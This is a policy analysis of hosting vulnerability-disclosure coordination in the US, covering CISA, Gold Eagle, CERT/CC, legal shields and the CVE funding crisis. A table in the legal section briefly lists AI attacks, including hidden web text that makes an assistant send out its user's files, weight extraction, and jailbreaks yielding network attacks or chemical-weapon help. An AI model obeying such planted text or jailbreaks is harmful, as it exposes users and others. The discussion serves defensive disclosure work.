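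Reporting to a nonprofit would give the company only limited protection, because officials could still learn about the model from their own tests or from published advisories. The company would gain some time and perhaps some control over how officials found out. Anthropic evidently did not value this much, since it reported the cryptographic weaknesses to the government at about the same time as the June order or after it. Anthropic's behaviour does not show how many smaller developers kept quiet, since those that did would leave no trace.

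Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO that companies may hesitate to tell the government about an unfixed vulnerability in their own software because they don't know what protection they would get. He cited SolarWinds, the software company whose product Russian spies used to get into federal agencies in 2020. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company and its security chief in 2023 over what they had told investors about security, then dropped the case in 2025. Security chiefs who remember the lawsuit will probably consult a lawyer before reporting a flaw to an agency, even though the case wasn't about a report to a disclosure coordinator.

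### The Tor subpoena

A university host is also within the government's reach. In early 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, were using Defense Department funding to study ways to unmask users of Tor. Tor is a network that hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through a series of volunteers' computers, called relays. That summer, Tor's developers discovered an attack that they believed was the institute's work. It used about 115 relays that had joined the network in January, which marked traffic at one end of the network so that the attacker could recognise it at the other.

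The researchers had planned to present their work at the Black Hat security conference in August. The conference removed the talk from its program in July because the university had not approved the material for release. The Tor Project, the nonprofit that maintains the software, said it had spent months asking the researchers for information and had received only hints. It removed the relays on July 4 and published an explanation later that month.

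The FBI then obtained some of the results, including the internet address of a man accused of helping to run Silk Road 2.0, an online drug market. A federal judge in his case confirmed in February 2016 that the institute had observed the address during its research and that investigators had subpoenaed it. The Tor Project had alleged that the FBI paid the university at least $1 million for the attack. The university replied that it complies with lawful subpoenas and receives no money for doing so.

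The episode counts against the third position in two ways. An organisation that teaches others to tell the supplier about a flaw seems to have told this supplier very little while the attack was running on a live network. It also held data that investigators wanted, and being outside government did not stop them from getting it. However, this was a research project, not a disclosure case. No finder had entrusted the flaw to CERT/CC, and the case is not evidence that investigators have ever gone through CERT/CC's coordination files.

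A subpoena would be just as effective against the Linux Foundation or Chainguard, though a private host can challenge it in court, and the finder may hear about it. The surest protection is for the host not to have the information. A coordinator can delete the finder's identity once it has no more questions, as NASA does with pilots, and FLARE-AI keeps no central copy of the reports it delivers.

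### China's reporting rule

Since September 1, 2021, China has required companies that supply network products there to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a vulnerability within 48 hours of learning of it. The government lets its intelligence agencies see these reports. The rules encourage researchers to report to the ministry but do not require it. They also restrict what researchers may publish before a fix exists, and forbid them to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the supplier.

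Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced the path of these reports in *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. They found that the ministry shares its database with China's national computer emergency team, whose partners include a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. The bureau could therefore see a flaw days after the supplier did, and usually well before any patch. They documented the channels and institutional ties but could not follow a particular flaw from a company's report to a Chinese attack.

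Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers had increased their use of previously unknown flaws, and said the new rules had probably contributed. The timing is consistent with that, but the evidence is indirect, and a well-funded intelligence service might have used more of these flaws anyway.

The pressure on finders is easier to see. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business followed standard coordinated disclosure practice by reporting Log4Shell, a very serious vulnerability in a widely used logging library, to the library's volunteer maintainers. The following month, Chinese media reported that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

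American arrangements are very different, since reporting to Gold Eagle is voluntary and researchers can publish what they like. But Cary and Del Rosso's finding is relevant to any host, because the intelligence service only had to be a partner of an organisation that could read the database, not run the database itself. A finder assessing Gold Eagle, or a nonprofit hub with dozens of corporate members, should ask for a list of everyone with access, not just who runs the host.

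Microsoft has already changed what it shares because of the Chinese rule. It gives security firms details of flaws shortly before it publishes a patch, so they can prepare defences. In July 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws in its SharePoint software at about the time it sent out details of them, and Microsoft looked into whether a participant had leaked them. It then stopped sending sample attack code to participants in countries whose laws require them to report flaws to the government, including China.

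### One store of unfixed flaws

Thieves are a problem for every host. Katie Moussouris asked in Luta Security's post on Gold Eagle why anyone would hack a thousand organisations when they could hit "one bug jackpot." The size of the jackpot is easy to estimate. If reports arrive steadily, the number a host holds at any moment is

reports held = reports arriving per day × average days each stays open.

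CISA estimated in 2024 that 2,725 people a year would fill in its form, or about 7.5 a day. If each sent one report and each case stayed open for 45 days, the agency would hold around 340 unfixed flaws at a time. At 20,000 reports a year, it would hold about 2,500. These are upper limits, because some reports are duplicates or mistakes. A host can shrink this stock, which is a target for attackers, by closing cases faster, but a coordinator with too few analysts will accumulate a larger one.

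CISA has had trouble protecting its own systems. Its Amazon cloud keys spent six months in a public code repository, which Moussouris blames on missing procedures for routing and escalating a problem. She doesn't suggest that the keys gave access to stored vulnerability reports. In early 2024, intruders used flaws in Ivanti's remote-access products to get into two other CISA systems, one of which held chemical plants' security assessments. CISA had been warning others about those products. Its new platform may well be better protected, but the agency has published little that would let a finder check.

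Private hosts have also had break-ins. In 2015 Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, disclosed that an intruder had got into the restricted part of its bug tracker with a privileged user's password, which the user had apparently reused on another site. The intruder could read 53 reports of severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of them, but the other ten were still open, and one stayed open for almost a year. Somebody used at least one of the vulnerabilities to attack Firefox users. Former Microsoft employees told Reuters in 2017 that someone had broken into the company's internal database of unfixed flaws in 2013. Microsoft had not told the public about the break-in.

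A federal host has one disadvantage, because US agencies are already high-priority targets for foreign intelligence services. It can also call on the NSA for protection, but some finders would dislike the NSA's involvement more than the risk of theft. Spreading reports over several hosts limits what one break-in can expose, as Chainguard argues, but if a flaw that affects 40 suppliers goes to every host, a thief has more places to steal it from. A single host and a short embargo are safer for such a flaw.

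Cybersecurity Dive described VINCE in August as a massive target for criminals and hostile governments, because the administration was making it the main repository for nationally significant flaws. CISA's move in September split the collection into smaller stores. But the agency has no current reason to look at the inactive cases it left behind, and some may describe flaws that nobody fixed.

### Whom finders tell

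Surveys give only a partial idea of what finders want. In 2016, a group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, surveyed about 400 security researchers. Some 92% said they generally took part in some form of coordinated disclosure. Asked why they might not work with a supplier, 60% cited the threat of legal action. Only 15% expected a bounty, while 70% expected regular communication about the bug. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programs, found in 2018 that almost a quarter of the hackers it surveyed had at some point not reported a flaw because the affected company had no channel for reporting it.

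These surveys asked about suppliers and did not ask finders to choose between CISA, CERT/CC and a nonprofit. They are also several years old, and finders who distrust everybody probably didn't respond. Still, the results suggest that many finders care more about getting a prompt reply and not being sued than about the host's position within the federal government.

Finders have been more willing to report flaws to government than the arguments about spying would suggest. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, has accepted reports about its own systems since 2016, and by March 2024 it had received 50,000 of them. Researchers will clearly talk to the military when it promises not to prosecute them and fixes what they find. But the Pentagon wants flaws in its own systems fixed, so its total doesn't show whether finders would also report flaws that are more useful to an intelligence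 agency unfixed, such as one in a phone that foreign officials carry.

Moussouris's objection that Treasury lacks relationships with finders fits this evidence. Finders can learn from a host's past cases, but not from its charter, whether it keeps to the agreed date and whether details leak. The Defense Department had no such record when it started in 2016 and built one over several years, so Treasury's lack of relationships is not permanent. But it is a serious weakness for a program that is asking for unfixed flaws now.

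CISA can partly make up for this by receiving the reports itself, since a finder who submits a case through its platform deals with CISA staff and may never speak to anyone at Treasury. That works only if finders also know what Treasury can see. A researcher who trusts CISA's analysts has less reason to send them a report if Treasury, which has a bank regulator and a seat on the equities board, can open the same file.

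## Legal authority and legal protection

A federal agency has some legal powers that a university or foundation lacks, and supporters of a government host often cite these powers. CISA can issue subpoenas and give orders to other agencies. But its powers mostly concern the people who run vulnerable systems, and none lets it make a private supplier fix a flaw.

### What CISA can order

CISA's power to coordinate disclosures comes from one sentence in the U.S. Code section *National cybersecurity and communications integration center*. It doesn't make the role exclusive, so CERT/CC and Akrites need no licence to do the same work.

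The same law gives CISA's director "sole and unreviewable discretion" over who gets assistance and information, and helping one company gives no other company a right to the same help. For example, a small water utility that CISA left out of an early warning couldn't use this law to demand the warning.

Congress gave CISA a more unusual power in January 2021. A scan of the internet may reveal a vulnerable industrial controller at a numerical address, but often only the internet provider knows whose it is. CISA can make the provider say. CISA's *Subpoena Process* describes how this works:

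1. An analyst finds an internet-connected system with a specific flaw, has reason to believe that it relates to critical infrastructure, and can't identify the owner.
2. CISA assesses the risk and coordinates the subpoena with the Justice Department.
3. CISA sends a digitally signed subpoena, for example to the owner's internet provider. It can ask for the customer's name, address, subscriber number and type and length of service, and for nothing else. One subpoena can cover at most 20 devices.
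4. Within seven days of learning who the owner is, CISA tells the owner about the flaw and the subpoena. The owner doesn't have to respond.

If the provider refuses, the Justice Department can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. A private host could run the same scan but could not make the provider name its customer, so a utility with an exposed pump controller might not get a warning.

The power is much less useful earlier in a case. CISA can't use it to find the author of an abandoned library or to list the companies whose products contain a flawed AI model. It doesn't cover home computers, phones or consumer routers. CISA can't use it to unmask an anonymous finder either, although the FBI has other ways to do that. An outside coordinator could also get most of the benefit by giving CISA the address and asking it to find the owner.

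*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* notes that CISA's binding directives generally don't apply to private organisations. But they can put pressure on suppliers, because the government is a large customer. In early 2024, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Ivanti's remote-access products, which attackers were exploiting. A supplier may take such an order more seriously than an advisory. But CISA could give the order without being the coordinator. The security firm Volexity had found the attacks and worked with Ivanti on the disclosure.

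CISA's main threat against an uncooperative supplier is to publish the vulnerability after 45 days. CERT/CC, which has no statutory powers, also has a 45-day policy.

Other agencies can compel some suppliers. Since 2023, a company that wants to sell a new internet-connected medical device has had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for handling vulnerabilities, including coordinated disclosure. The FDA can act on a report about such a device regardless of who hosts the coordinator. A coordinator therefore needs good contacts with regulators but doesn't need to be hosted by one, and suppliers may speak more freely if it isn't.

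### What the 2015 act protects

The government has a better argument on protecting people who share information. The main protection is the 2015 information-sharing act. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, private parties may share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government or each other, but only for a cybersecurity purpose. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) counts a security vulnerability, or a method of exploiting one, as an indicator. A patch or workaround can be a defensive measure.

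The act covers companies, nonprofits and individuals but not foreign powers, so a researcher working alone can qualify. Anyone sharing an indicator must first remove personal information that they know has nothing to do with the threat. Anyone receiving one must protect it from unauthorised access. In return, they get several kinds of protection:

- Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits against private parties over the sharing, under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability*.
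- Competitors can exchange flaws and help each other fix them without breaking antitrust law. They still can't use the exchange to fix prices, divide up a market or swap customer lists.
- Government agencies must withhold the information from anyone who files a public-records request.
- Companies that share with the government keep their trade-secret protection and legal privilege.
- Regulators can't use what a company shares with the government to take action against its lawful activities, although they can use it to inform new cybersecurity rules.

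The protections against lawsuits and antitrust claims also apply when private parties share information with each other. A bank that reports a flaw to Akrites can therefore get the same protections as one that reports it to CISA. This weakens the claim that only a government host can offer legal protection.

Legal protection is simpler to get when sharing with a private coordinator than with the federal government. The U.S. Code generally requires electronic sharing with the federal government to go through a process run by the Department of Homeland Security, except for follow-up conversations and communications between a regulated company and its own federal regulator. The President can designate another agency to run an additional process after giving Congress 30 days' notice, but can't choose the Defense Department or the NSA.

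This is awkward for Gold Eagle, which the Treasury leads. A software company that emailed a report of a flaw directly to the Treasury might not get the shield unless the President had designated the department. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned companies in July not to assume that a report sent through Carnegie Mellon's platform counted as sharing with the federal government. If it doesn't count, the act might still protect the report as sharing between private parties, but the protections that bind government agencies might not apply. CISA's move to its own platform helps because those reports now go directly to Homeland Security, but it doesn't prove that the platform is the process the act requires.

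The act also loosely restricts how the government may use shared information. Agencies may use it for cybersecurity and to respond to specific threats of death or serious economic harm. They may also use it to investigate and prosecute certain crimes, including computer fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. A finder who broke into a system to discover a flaw doesn't gain immunity by reporting it.

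The rules on who receives the information are a bigger problem. Homeland Security must have procedures for passing indicators to all the "appropriate Federal entities" as quickly as is practical. The U.S. Code lists these as the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury, plus the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Sharing this widely makes sense for a malicious web address that every agency should block at once. The department's automated program mainly handles signs that an attack is imminent, under way or over, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). An unfixed flaw is also an indicator, but sharing it with everyone on the list would include the departments that many finders want to avoid.

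A promise to keep intelligence agencies out of Gold Eagle's cases would reassure those finders, but it may be hard to reconcile with this rule. CISA could reply that its disclosure program operates under a different law, which it does cite as its authority. In that case, finders would need to know whether the 2015 act protects their reports at all. Officials have said that Gold Eagle depends on the act, so they should explain whether the act's distribution rule also applies to it.

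### Whether an AI flaw counts

The act protects someone who shares information about an AI flaw only if the flaw fits definitions that Congress wrote for ordinary computer security. A "security vulnerability" is a feature of hardware, software or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A "security control" guards against unauthorised efforts to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the information in it. AI flaws range from those that fit these definitions easily to those that hardly fit at all.

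| Example | What it endangers | Fit with the definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text on a web page makes an AI assistant send out its user's files | The user's information | Good |
| An attacker recovers part of a model's weights through its public interface | The developer's information | Good |
| A jailbreak gets a model to write an attack on a bank's network | Somebody else's information system | Arguable |
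| A jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a chemical weapon | People | Poor |
| A chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice without any trick | A person | None |

In computer security, "integrity" usually means that nobody has altered the data or the program without permission, and most jailbreaks alter neither. A developer could still argue that a model's refusals are part of how the system should work, so any jailbreak harms its integrity, and a court might accept this. Under the law, however, merely violating a consumer product's terms of service is not a "cybersecurity threat". The definition of a vulnerability has no such exclusion, so this doesn't settle the question, but it does suggest that Congress wasn't thinking about customers who misuse a product they are allowed to use.

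Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, thinks the act's definitions could cover "a lot of what we need for AI". But he also said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that Congress should update them to include things like distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's model. The Congressional Research Service notes that the act doesn't specifically address AI.

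Frontier Model Forum members that exchange jailbreaks therefore have less certain protection than banks that exchange software bugs. Ordinary antitrust law probably allows most of what they do. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement among competitors to delay releasing their models until they had all fixed a flaw would be riskier, because it would restrict what they sell.

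The definitions may also limit CISA. Its authority to receive reports refers to security vulnerabilities related to critical infrastructure, and the same definition of a vulnerability applies. A jailbreak that produces advice on poisons might be outside that authority. A nonprofit needs no statute to accept such a report, so its legal position is simpler for this kind of flaw.

### The expiry dates

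Congress originally passed the act for ten years, and it lapsed on September 30, 2025. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reported that Congress restored it on November 12, but only through January 30, 2026. It lapsed again for a few days. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* reports that a law signed on February 3 extended it to September 30, 2026, and made the extension retroactive to the first lapse.

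This year, a stopgap funding bill moved the act's expiration from September 30 to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On December 8, the House introduced another stopgap, which would fund the government through March 19 and extend the act again. The Senate was still negotiating a larger package (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

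Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, has refused to allow a long-term renewal unless Congress also bars the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is largely about CISA's past work on online misinformation and has little to do with vulnerabilities. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the agency with the law, which has the same initials.

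Most others involved want a long renewal. The Trump administration has asked for one without conditions, and 35 business groups asked in November for ten years (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House's annual defence bill included a ten-year extension, but the Senate's did not. The prospects should improve in 2027, because Paul's time as chair is ending and his expected successor, Maggie Hassan, has co-sponsored a ten-year renewal.

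At the launch of Gold Eagle, a senior White House official told reporters that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the act were not renewed, The Record reported. But a lapse would not close Gold Eagle, because CISA's authority to receive reports and coordinate disclosures is in a separate law that doesn't expire with the act. The Congressional Research Service thinks that Homeland Security's automated sharing system might also survive, because the department was building it under other authorities before the act passed. Reports shared before a lapse would stay protected, but people who shared new ones would lose the act's protection.

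A lapse in CISA 2015 would also hurt private hubs, because they rely on the same legal protections. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* warned that the 2025 lapse increased legal risk particularly for companies sharing with one another. Hosting a hub outside government therefore would not protect it from Congress's indecision.

The shield's effect on behaviour is hard to judge. The Congressional Research Service warns that without the act, private exchanges of threat information, and even the market for some security services, "may collapse". That doesn't seem to have happened during the lapses. Daniel said he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Such reluctance would hurt Gold Eagle more than an established group,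 because a new clearinghouse depends on companies that have never sent it anything, and their lawyers have to approve a new practice under a law that may expire within weeks.

*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* suggests contracts as a fallback. Gold Eagle could put confidentiality rules in its terms of participation, and private hubs can do the same for their members. However, a contract can't create an antitrust exemption or stop an outsider from suing.

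### Who else can get the file

Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which doesn't apply to private bodies such as the Linux Foundation. CISA now runs its own platform, so the cases on it are agency records, and CISA needs a legal reason to withhold them. The 2015 act provides one. If it lapsed, CISA would have to rely on more general exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information. Whether FOIA applied was less clear when Carnegie Mellon held CISA's cases, because the law also covers some records that a contractor keeps for an agency.

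A federal host can offer one protection that private hosts can't. Under a 2002 law, a company can ask Homeland Security to treat a submission as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information. If the department accepts, it must keep the information from public-records requesters, and regulators can't use it against the company. The law also restricts its use in civil lawsuits. Unlike the 2015 act, the program has no expiry date, and K&L Gates recommends that companies consider it separately. The program would suit a flaw in software that controls a power station, but a flaw in a consumer chatbot would probably not qualify.

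Once a flaw is fixed, strict secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to learn how the coordinator handled it. A journalist might want to know how long CISA waited before notifying a supplier, or whether a large company got extra time. Public-records law gives the journalist some chance of finding out, depending on which exemptions apply, but a foundation acting as coordinator can refuse the request.

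Lawsuits can also expose a coordinator's records. If a hospital sues a software supplier after an attack, it may want the coordinator's dated notices and the supplier's replies to find out when the supplier learned of the flaw. The hospital can subpoena a private coordinator, which can ask the judge to narrow the demand or keep the documents confidential. Records are harder to get from a federal agency that isn't a party to the case. Agencies have their own rules for such demands, and a litigant who is refused may have to bring a separate case to challenge the decision.

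A federal host therefore protects a file from private litigants somewhat better than a non-governmental one does. The advantage is limited because the hospital can get many of the same messages from the supplier it is suing. It matters most for records that only the coordinator has, such as private messages from the finder. Criminal investigators can get records from either kind of host, as the Tor case showed.

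### Legal risks for finders

The 2015 act protects people who share information about a flaw, but not the testing that uncovered it. The act lets a private party monitor its own systems, or another party's with written consent. It doesn't change contracts or terms of service. A researcher who breaks a developer's rules to find a flaw can still lose her account, even if the law protects the report she sends to a coordinator.

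The main federal computer-crime law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to get into a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that a person with legitimate access to information doesn't violate the law merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. The ruling helps someone who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account, but it is less clear that it helps someone who returns under a new name after the developer has banned her.

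In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline charges over good-faith security research. The policy makes it much safer for Gold Eagle or any other coordinator to invite reports from the public. But K&L Gates points out that any administration can change it, finders can't enforce it in court, and it has no effect on private lawsuits or state computer-crime laws. The policy also describes good-faith research as work on security flaws, so a researcher who looks for biased or dangerous answers from an AI model has a weaker claim to its protection.

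Researchers also face risk under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions, and one covers good-faith security research. In October 2024 the Librarian refused to add one for researchers who test AI models for bias and other harmful outputs. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies that control access to the models, rather than from the ban on bypassing locks. If that is right, even a broad exemption wouldn't stop a developer from closing a researcher's account.

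A full safe harbour would therefore need several parties to agree. The Justice Department can decline to prosecute, the Librarian of Congress can exempt researchers from the ban on bypassing digital locks, and a developer can promise not to sue or ban them. Only Congress could bind all of these parties. A coordinator, whether a federal agency or a foundation, has no power to give a finder any of these protections.

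In 2020, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies promising not to pursue legal action against good-faith researchers who test their systems. This is the best example of a federal power that directly helps people who find vulnerabilities. It worked because agencies, unlike private developers, have to follow CISA's directives.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes the companies that could sue or ban researchers for testing their models. If the Forum opened its exchange to independent researchers, it could require every member to adopt the promises that Longpre and Appel recommend, whereas CISA could only ask companies to adopt them. The Forum might therefore give AI researchers the most useful legal protection despite having the least legal authority, provided its members were willing to bind themselves.

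### Compulsory reporting in Europe

Since September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. The law covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, but generally not online services that aren't part of a product.

A manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go through a single platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Companies that don't comply can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

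Dozens of security experts objected to the plan in an open letter in October 2023. They warned that many government bodies would learn about unpatched vulnerabilities, which intelligence services might use and criminals might steal the details of. They also feared that the plan would disrupt cooperation between researchers and suppliers. They wanted a ban on using the reports for intelligence or surveillance, and proposed that companies report only after a fix was available.

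EU lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline but addressed some of these concerns in the final text. The reporting duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has exploited the flaw, and the law's preamble says it shouldn't cover flaws found through good-faith testing. The national team that first receives a report can also delay sharing it with other countries for security reasons, including while a coordinated disclosure is in progress. Such a delay reduces the number of governments that learn of a flaw early, but it doesn't address the experts' worry about what the first government might do with that knowledge.

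The European duty is much narrower than China's, which also covers vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited. It does not affect most of a coordinator's work, because whoever finds a new flaw still decides whom to tell. The larger change is due in December 2027, when the same law will require manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities without delay for as long as they support a product. CISA and Gold Eagle cannot impose such a requirement.

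An American company that sells software in Europe may now have to report an exploited flaw to European authorities within a day, but no general rule requires it to tell CISA. The Congressional Research Service says lawmakers could consider requiring security firms, cloud providers or infrastructure operators to share threat information under the 2015 act. Such a law could name CERT/CC as the recipient as easily as CISA, but a government agency would still have to enforce it.

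## Money, staff and continuity

A large disclosure case can take six months, and someone has to manage it throughout. If the coordinator loses its funding or analysts halfway through, dozens of suppliers may know about an unfixed flaw while nobody is arranging a publication date. A finder has to judge whether the host will still have enough staff next year.

The CVE program offers the best recent evidence. Like CERT/CC, it is funded by the federal government and run by an outside organization, in this case MITRE. In April 2025 it came within a day of having to stop adding vulnerabilities to its list.

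### The CVE contract crisis

On April 15, 2025, Yosry Barsoum, a vice president at MITRE, warned the CVE program's board in a letter that MITRE's contract was about to expire. The letter leaked almost immediately, according to runZero's *CVE Marches On* (2025), a board member's account of the episode. MITRE said the existing list would stay online but it would add no new entries after April 16, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025).

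Freezing the CVE list would soon have caused trouble for coordinators. In Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program*, Tim Peck of the security firm Securonix warned that suppliers and researchers might be unable to get or publish CVE identifiers. He expected this to delay disclosures and notes about patches, giving attackers more time.

CISA at first confirmed that the contract was lapsing. That evening, with hours left, it changed course and extended the contract by 11 months, to March 16, 2026. It announced the extension the next morning. According to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025), the contract was worth $57.8 million and already contained an option to extend, so CISA didn't need a new law or agreement.

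By then several board members had announced an alternative, the CVE Foundation. They had been planning it for about a year because they thought dependence on one government threatened the program's neutrality and survival. They wanted to move the program to a nonprofit with international governance and money from governments, companies and other nonprofits.

CISA rejected the idea that it was unreliable. In August 2025 Chris Butera, a senior official in its cybersecurity division, promised that the agency would keep funding the CVE Program. The Record's *CISA pledges to continue backing CVE Program after April funding fiasco* (2025) reports his explanation that there had been no funding issue, only "a contract administration issue" that CISA resolved before the contract lapsed. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Barsoum's statement in April crediting CISA with finding "incremental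 funding" to keep the program going.

Which account is right doesn't much matter to anyone who depends on the program, since a program can stop because it runs out of money or, even when it has money, because nobody signs the paperwork. The paperwork problem may be harder to guard against, since Congress can provide the money but can't make an official renew a contract on time. The next day, Brian Behlendorf, who helped start the Apache web server project, wrote on a security mailing list that it would be a long time before anyone could take US government funding for "something this obvious" for granted (Behlendorf, 2025, *CVE program averts swift end*).

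### What replaced the extension

The second deadline passed without incident. At its meeting on January 21, 2026, the CVE Board (2026) was told that funding would not run out in March and that plans for the program extended well beyond then. CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that the program had moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget.

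Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, called this a huge change. As he understood it, the program had competed with other projects for CISA's leftover funds. A month after his remarks appeared, the CISA official responsible for the program said that funding had "never been an issue". If Allor is right, the program's funding was less secure than CISA admitted, even if the April scare was an administrative mistake.

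Outsiders can't check how secure the new arrangement is. A source close to the program described it to CSO Online as "a mystery contract with a mystery number". A board member repeatedly asked to see the contract, and MITRE refused, citing legal protections. A public-records request for it had also received no answer by March. The board therefore advises on a program without knowing how long its funding will last or how easily CISA could end it.

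The scare had lasting effects outside the United States. The European Union launched its own vulnerability database in May 2025, and by March 2026 there was reportedly talk of amending the Cyber Resilience Act to refer to a European identifier instead of a CVE number. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, had reserved blocks of CVE identifiers in case the system faltered. These precautions make a complete stoppage less damaging, but they also make it more likely that one flaw will get several identifiers.

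Congress may pass a law on the program, which could make it harder for CISA to abandon it. On June 29, 2026, the House Rules Committee allowed the House to consider an amendment on the program as part of the annual defence bill, according to runZero (2026). In January, the board had discussed earlier draft language from Congress. Members said that, as far as they knew, nobody had consulted the program about it, and they were uncomfortable with very detailed rules. Even if a law passes, CISA could have a permanent duty to run the program but too little money to do so, because Congress generally decides each year's spending in separate bills.

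### Fewer people at CISA

CISA began 2025 with about 3,400 employees and had lost about a third of them by November 2026. CyberScoop reported that the losses included nearly 200 workers fired around the start of the government shutdown in October 2025. For fiscal 2026, the White House asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by nearly $500 million, or about a sixth, but House appropriators proposed a much smaller cut.

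These totals don't show how many people handle disclosure cases, which are a small part of CISA's work. The Vulnerability Response and Coordination Branch, which handles them, lost its chief when Lindsey Cerkovnik left. A new chief can learn the procedures quickly but needs longer to learn which suppliers answer their email and which finders exaggerate.

At the end of September 2026, CISA ended the weekly bulletin of new vulnerabilities it had published since 2004. The agency said it was moving from ranking flaws by severity to ranking them by risk (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*). The change is reasonable, because a weekly list of everything is not much help when there is far too much to fix. It also relieves a smaller staff of a regular job.

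CISA also needs staff to use its legal powers. By August 2025 it had contacted more than 3,000 organisations about industrial control systems exposed to the internet, in some cases after using its subpoena power to find out who owned them. Butera said that in more than 80% of cases the agency got at least some of the devices taken offline. This work requires staff to identify each owner, explain the problem and follow up.

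Federal agencies are also vulnerable to shutdowns, whichever administration is in power. When Congress fails to pass a budget, they have to send many employees home, while suppliers and attackers keep working. Homeland Security's plan for the October 2025 shutdown kept only about a third of CISA's staff at work. In April 2026 the department was in another shutdown, and Cerkovnik told the VulnCon conference that it was complicating decisions, including whether she could spend money on attending. She was speaking about outreach, not casework.

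An outside operator can usually keep working through a shutdown if the agency has already committed the money. Longer-lasting government spending cuts put it at greater risk. CPO Magazine reported that by April 2025 MITRE had laid off 440 employees, partly because of federal cuts, and had lost contracts worth $28 million. A cut at CISA wouldn't close Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, whose main sponsor is the Defense Department, but it could remove the institute's money for coordinating disclosures.

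### The National Vulnerability Database

NIST ran short of capacity before the cuts at CISA began. It maintains the National Vulnerability Database, which adds details such as a severity score and the affected products to each entry on the CVE list. NIST calls this enrichment. Security teams use the details to decide what to patch, and many commercial scanning tools rely on them.

NIST fell behind on enriching vulnerability entries in early 2024 and has not caught up. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year before. NIST (2026) says it enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference in April that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*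 (2026).

So on April 15, 2026, NIST gave up trying to enrich everything. It now gives priority to three groups of vulnerabilities, which Security Boulevard's *NIST, Overrun by Massive Numbers of Submitted CVEs, Limits Analysis Work* (2026) lists:

- those on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are exploiting
- those in software that federal agencies use
- those in "critical software" as defined under a 2021 executive order

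NIST still lists the others but marks them as lowest priority. It also moved the whole backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Users can email NIST to request a particular entry, which it will add if it has time.

The shortage is likely to get worse. Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, counted 48,171 new CVEs in 2025, about 6,000 more than NIST enriched that year, which was its best. For 2026, an international association of incident response teams forecast 50,000 and Gamblin forecast 70,135, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). If NIST matched its 2025 output, it would leave between 8,000 and 28,000 of those entries without details.

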